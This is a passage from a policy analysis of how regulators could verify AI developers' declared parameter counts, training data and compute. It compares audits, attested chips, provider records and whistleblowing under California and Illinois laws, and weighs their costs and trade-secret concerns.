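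Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). None of the California laws described here requires a parameter count, so they give such an audit no reason to include one. An audit could cover the controls behind a training data summary under AB 2013, or how a developer tracks whether it has passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, but good controls don't guarantee that a particular figure is correct.

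The audits are also voluntary, since SB 813 does not make them a condition of developing or operating a model in California, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The software trade association BSA welcomed the August amendments that made this clear, but still called the framework premature. Under AB 1405, the auditor must give a signed report to the audited company, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The digest mentions no duty to send the report to the state.

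An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires major developers of frontier models to undergo annual independent audits, StateScoop reports. The article describes the law as covering transparency, safety and compliance, and doesn't mention parameter counts or training data.

A law that regulates models by parameter count and training data could borrow California's rules on independence. The state will consider whether a verification organisation is free of the developer's control. The organisation may charge the developer market rates, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it, and from retaliating against employees who blow the whistle.

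McKernon and colleagues would keep most of the work inside government. They warn against outsourcing it, citing reliance on credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. They also think running a registry would help governments build technical expertise. The EU could follow either approach, because the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

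### Proof or attestation

A verifier using replay, a mathematical proof or attested chips doesn't have to trust the developer's logs. Only replay requires the developer to show any of its data. Each method could show that the declaration of 35 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens was false. A partial replay could still miss a little undeclared data, and all three methods could miss a second model trained elsewhere. A law couldn't yet rely on these methods for the largest models, because nobody has shown that they work on training runs with thousands of chips.

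### Trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object to giving outsiders their training data, but the parameter count is much less sensitive. It mainly helps a competitor estimate what the model costs to run, and OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3. xAI's complaint about California's AB 2013 concerned publication, so confidential filing would avoid much of it.

A confidential database could still leak. McKernon and colleagues warn registry administrators to be extremely cautious about storing anything that could help others build more advanced models. Their registry would therefore hold only a high-level description of each model's architecture. For training data, the regulator could keep the declared totals and the hashes, while the developer kept the detailed records for an auditor to inspect on site.

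Under SB 813, a verification organisation may remove trade secrets from the documents it sends to the state, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for audits of parameter count and training data would let a regulator return to the evidence in a dispute.

### Cost to small developers

Declaring a parameter count costs almost nothing, and providers already have the billing records for a matching check. Audits are more expensive. In 2026, an outside investigation by METR into a security incident involving OpenAI's models used about $400,000 in API credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of SB 813's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. That is only a rough guide to the cost of auditing size or data, since the investigation had a different purpose. OpenAI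 supplied the credits for free, which shows how an investigator can come to depend on the company it is investigating.

The same sum would be minor for a leading developer but unaffordable for many small ones. The table compares it with the optimistic rental prices given earlier for training runs.

| Training compute | Price of the run | $400,000 as a share of that price |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | $70,000 | About 570% |
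| 10^25 operations | $7 million | About 6% |
| 10^26 operations | $70 million | About 0.6% |

A regulator could therefore require full audits only for the largest runs. That would leave out many of the small biological models for which a data rule matters most, but the regulator could require a narrower check for those. Reviewing 4,000 random items, the minimum in China's assessments, would take 67 hours at one minute each. If the regulator drew the sample and paid the reviewer, the developer would only have to provide access to the data.

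McKernon and colleagues keep costs down by setting the registration threshold above the models already on the market in 2024 and by asking mostly for information developers already have. Developers could also group related models into families and keep full entries for only the most capable ones. For a rule on data, a family entry could hide an important difference, such as further training on biological sequences that only one version received.

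### Developers that own their data centres

When a developer trains in its own data centre, there is no independent record to match against its declaration. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could record their internal compute use as a cloud provider would, but those records would also come from the developer.

Chipmakers' sales records would at least show how many chips the company had bought, but this would set only a very loose limit on how much computation it could have used for training. Running at full speed for a month, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for 40 training runs the size of the one in the example. The electricity company's meter readings could tighten this limit.

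For developers that own their chips, a regulator should start with an audit. The auditor can count a model's parameters wherever it was trained, and can inspect the data on site. The hardest part is finding a training run that the developer didn't report, because no outside company has a list of the developer's workloads. Whistleblowers would therefore matter more here than at a company that rents its chips.

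The table shows what each arrangement could establish. The provider's records in the third row come from an independent company, and the last two rows apply only if the developer has declared the run.

| Arrangement | Parameter count | Amount of data | Kind and sources of data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration alone | Whether it fits the other figures | Whether it fits the other figures | Nothing | Whether it fits the other figures |
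| Declaration with penalties and whistleblowers | A false figure, if an employee reports it | A false figure, if an employee reports it | A hidden source, if one of the few who know reports it | A false figure, if an employee reports it |
| Declaration matched to provider records and a list of workloads | Only N × D | Only N × D | Nothing | An upper limit and a fair estimate |
| Audit of files and logs | The exact number | The number of tokens, if the logs are genuine | The make-up and sources, if the files and logs are genuine | A good estimate, especially with provider records |
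| Proof or attestation | The exact number | The number of tokens, apart from small additions that a partial replay may miss | That the developer used the declared data, and with a full proof or a sealed run, no other | The compute of the declared run |
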